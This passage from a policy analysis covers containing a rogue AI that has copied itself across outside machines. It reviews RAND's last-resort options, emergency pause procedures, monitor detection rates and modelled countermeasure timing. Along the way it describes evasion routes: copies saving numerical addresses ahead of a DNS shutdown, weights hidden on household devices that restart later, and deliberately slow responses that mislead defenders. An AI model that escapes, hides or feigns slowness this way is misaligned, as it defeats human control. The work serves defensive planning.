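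Fast removal can also destroy evidence. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) puts collecting evidence and shutting down the activity in the same stage of the response. A cloud company can often do both by freezing a virtual machine and saving its memory, but investigators may have to choose between them on a hijacked household device.

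Some measures work only once. Suppose defenders know of a flaw that lets them disable any copy they have located. They have located 80% of the copies and expect to reach 99% in ten days, but each day there is a 5% chance that the copies fix the flaw before defenders use it. If defenders act now, 20% of the copies survive. If they wait, they have about a 60% chance of leaving only 1% and a 40% chance of being unable to use the flaw. Waiting makes sense only if near-complete removal is worth much more than a large reduction.

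These drawbacks matter less when a measure is easy to undo. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash, for accidents such as AI systems interacting too quickly for people to intervene. If an AI system deliberately resists control, he recommends that people authorize increasingly severe steps, from isolating particular systems to cutting networks and finally power.

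This kind of escalation applies pressure gradually, and he recommends it against the targets most able to learn from each step. He argues that cutting power could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so the decision needs strong evidence and the highest political authority. That is a good reason for caution about cutting power, the last step, but a weak reason to space out the earlier steps. Governments could authorize several of those beforehand and take them within hours, leaving the target little time to respond between steps.

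### RAND's assessment of last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the American policy research organization RAND, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice about a rogue AI that had spread worldwide and threatened human survival or the government. It considers three options: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools. The table divides the last two into variants.

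| Option | Expected effect | Main costs and obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Could destroy unshielded electronics and disrupt power; the effect inside data centers is very uncertain | Crippled power grids and a risk of nuclear retaliation |
| Withdrawing the main internet routes | Could make most of the internet unreachable, though a capable AI might set up other routes | Severe disruption to essential services; most of the network companies are probably outside the US |
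| Shutting down the root servers of the domain name system | Most name lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use numerical addresses | The same disruption; needs control of 12 operators, nine of them based in the US |
| Disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables | Would slow and divide internet traffic without stopping it | The same disruption; needs thousands of people at hundreds of sites |
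| "Digital vermin": self-copying programs that use up computing power | Could deny the rogue AI machines to run on | Might lose the competition or be hard to remove afterward |
| "Hunter/killer" AI that deletes rogue copies | Could eradicate the rogue AI | Might need so much freedom that people lose control of it as well |

The electromagnetic pulse is the fastest and harshest option, but it may be the least useful. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centers may have similar shielding. The attack could therefore leave the rogue AI running while destroying the power and communications that people need to fight it.

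Shutting down the root servers would take effect gradually, because many computers store the addresses they need locally. The copies of a rogue AI would have most of a day to save numerical addresses before lookups failed, so in practice they would have advance warning. Vermeer stresses that an internet shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

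He considers AI tools more likely to work, though still speculative. Defenders could give them whole data centers to run on, while rogue copies would have to find their own machines. As one example of combining options, he suggests sending in the tools first and then shutting down the internet to limit further spread. Gruetzemacher would contain the AI first and use the tools afterward, because the tools can't immediately cut off what it needs to survive. Sending in the tools first would warn the copies while they could still share a fix, but shutting down the internet first would block the tools' route to the copies.

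Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that prevention is therefore even more important, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. His pessimism applies to last resorts, not to local measures such as cutting power to a data center, which he deliberately left out.

Colgan and colleagues did examine cutting power and found that American officials could not count on it either. If the US government concluded tomorrow that an AI system had escaped, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity quickly enough. They might not know where it was running, and in two recent cases backup generators kept data centers running when the grid connection failed. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

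### Emergency plans and response times

AI companies can act much faster on their own computers. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI set out a new procedure in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses.

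At the copying speeds in Palisade's tests, a model that immediately began copying itself to outside machines could escape before the pause. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." Pausing one's own training run is easy to undo and does little harm to outsiders, so it suits an automatic rule better than almost any other measure.

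Defenders can start responding only once monitoring detects something. OpenAI believes that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. At the time, according to its account in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response but didn't. Anthropic reported a similar weakness when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. Of 40 simulated attacks, its monitors missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. A faster response does nothing about an attack that the monitors never detect, just as it does nothing about a copy in the unreachable share.

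Governments have made less progress. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant resources before anyone detects it. According to The Future Society's *AI Security Policy*, California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report AI incidents, but the US has no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

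In July 2026 two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the government would still depend on the company's cooperation. Such an order could also do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that most security professionals think only other AI can solve that problem.

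China's February 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing shows official concern, but not how quickly anyone could act.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. One is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. This also matters outside the laboratory because, as Gruetzemacher explains, a rogue system could leave its weights on household devices with a simple program that monitors the news and restarts the system once governments relax their controls.

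Working out what has happened may take longer than acting on it. When RAND staged a simulated White House meeting about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response (*Infinite Potential*). The most drastic measures need the most certainty, so they may also be the slowest to start. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that CISA issued new defensive guidance in December 2026. The call for speed differs in emphasis from the agency's older advice to study an intruder quietly before evicting it.

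### Acting without knowing the threshold

Nobody could calculate the critical rate for a rogue AI population in advance, because that would require knowing the heritable variation in a trait that nobody has defined. The design delay is easier to estimate. Researchers could put a captured copy in an isolated network, apply the planned countermeasure and measure how long the copy takes to get around it. But copies outside that network might have better hardware, and Somani and colleagues caution that models may behave differently in tests.

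A defender could also measure the delay in the field by deploying an obvious countermeasure, such as closing accounts opened with stolen cards, and timing the response. That would show only how fast the copies deal with something familiar, and an intelligent opponent might respond slowly on purpose or hold back its best method.

Estimates of the delay for software changes alone range from minutes to about two weeks, so it is quite possible to be wrong by a factor of ten. The next table shows how such an error would affect two plans based on an estimate of three days. One is a sweep that can reach every copy and halves their number every 5.4 hours. The other is a cutoff that can't reach 1% of the copies but halves the number of the rest every ten minutes. The figures are the expected number of copies left, out of 10,000, when the first designed variant is ready.

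| True design delay | Sweep | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 hours | About 4,000 | 100 |
| 3 days | 1 | 100 |
| 30 days | 0 | 100 |

A defender who mainly wants to limit the damage should choose the cutoff, because its result is the same in every row. Only the sweep offers a chance of removing every copy, but it fails badly if the delay is shorter than expected. A defender who can't determine L precisely therefore has good reason to work on extending the cutoff's coverage.

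Overestimating the copies' speed is a less serious mistake, but it can still harm innocent customers. If the true delay were 30 days, halving the population every 54 hours would have been enough, and staff would have had far more time to check for those customers. The company can limit the harm by suspending accounts instead of deleting them, since it can restore a suspended account the next day. Acting this quickly would be much harder to justify for an irreversible measure.

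Defenders can also prepare a second, unrelated countermeasure in case their estimate is wrong. If copies start to evade the sweep after seven hours instead of three days, defenders could use it at once against the remaining 4,000. If they began preparing it only then and needed two weeks, they would face about 100,000 copies by the time it was ready.
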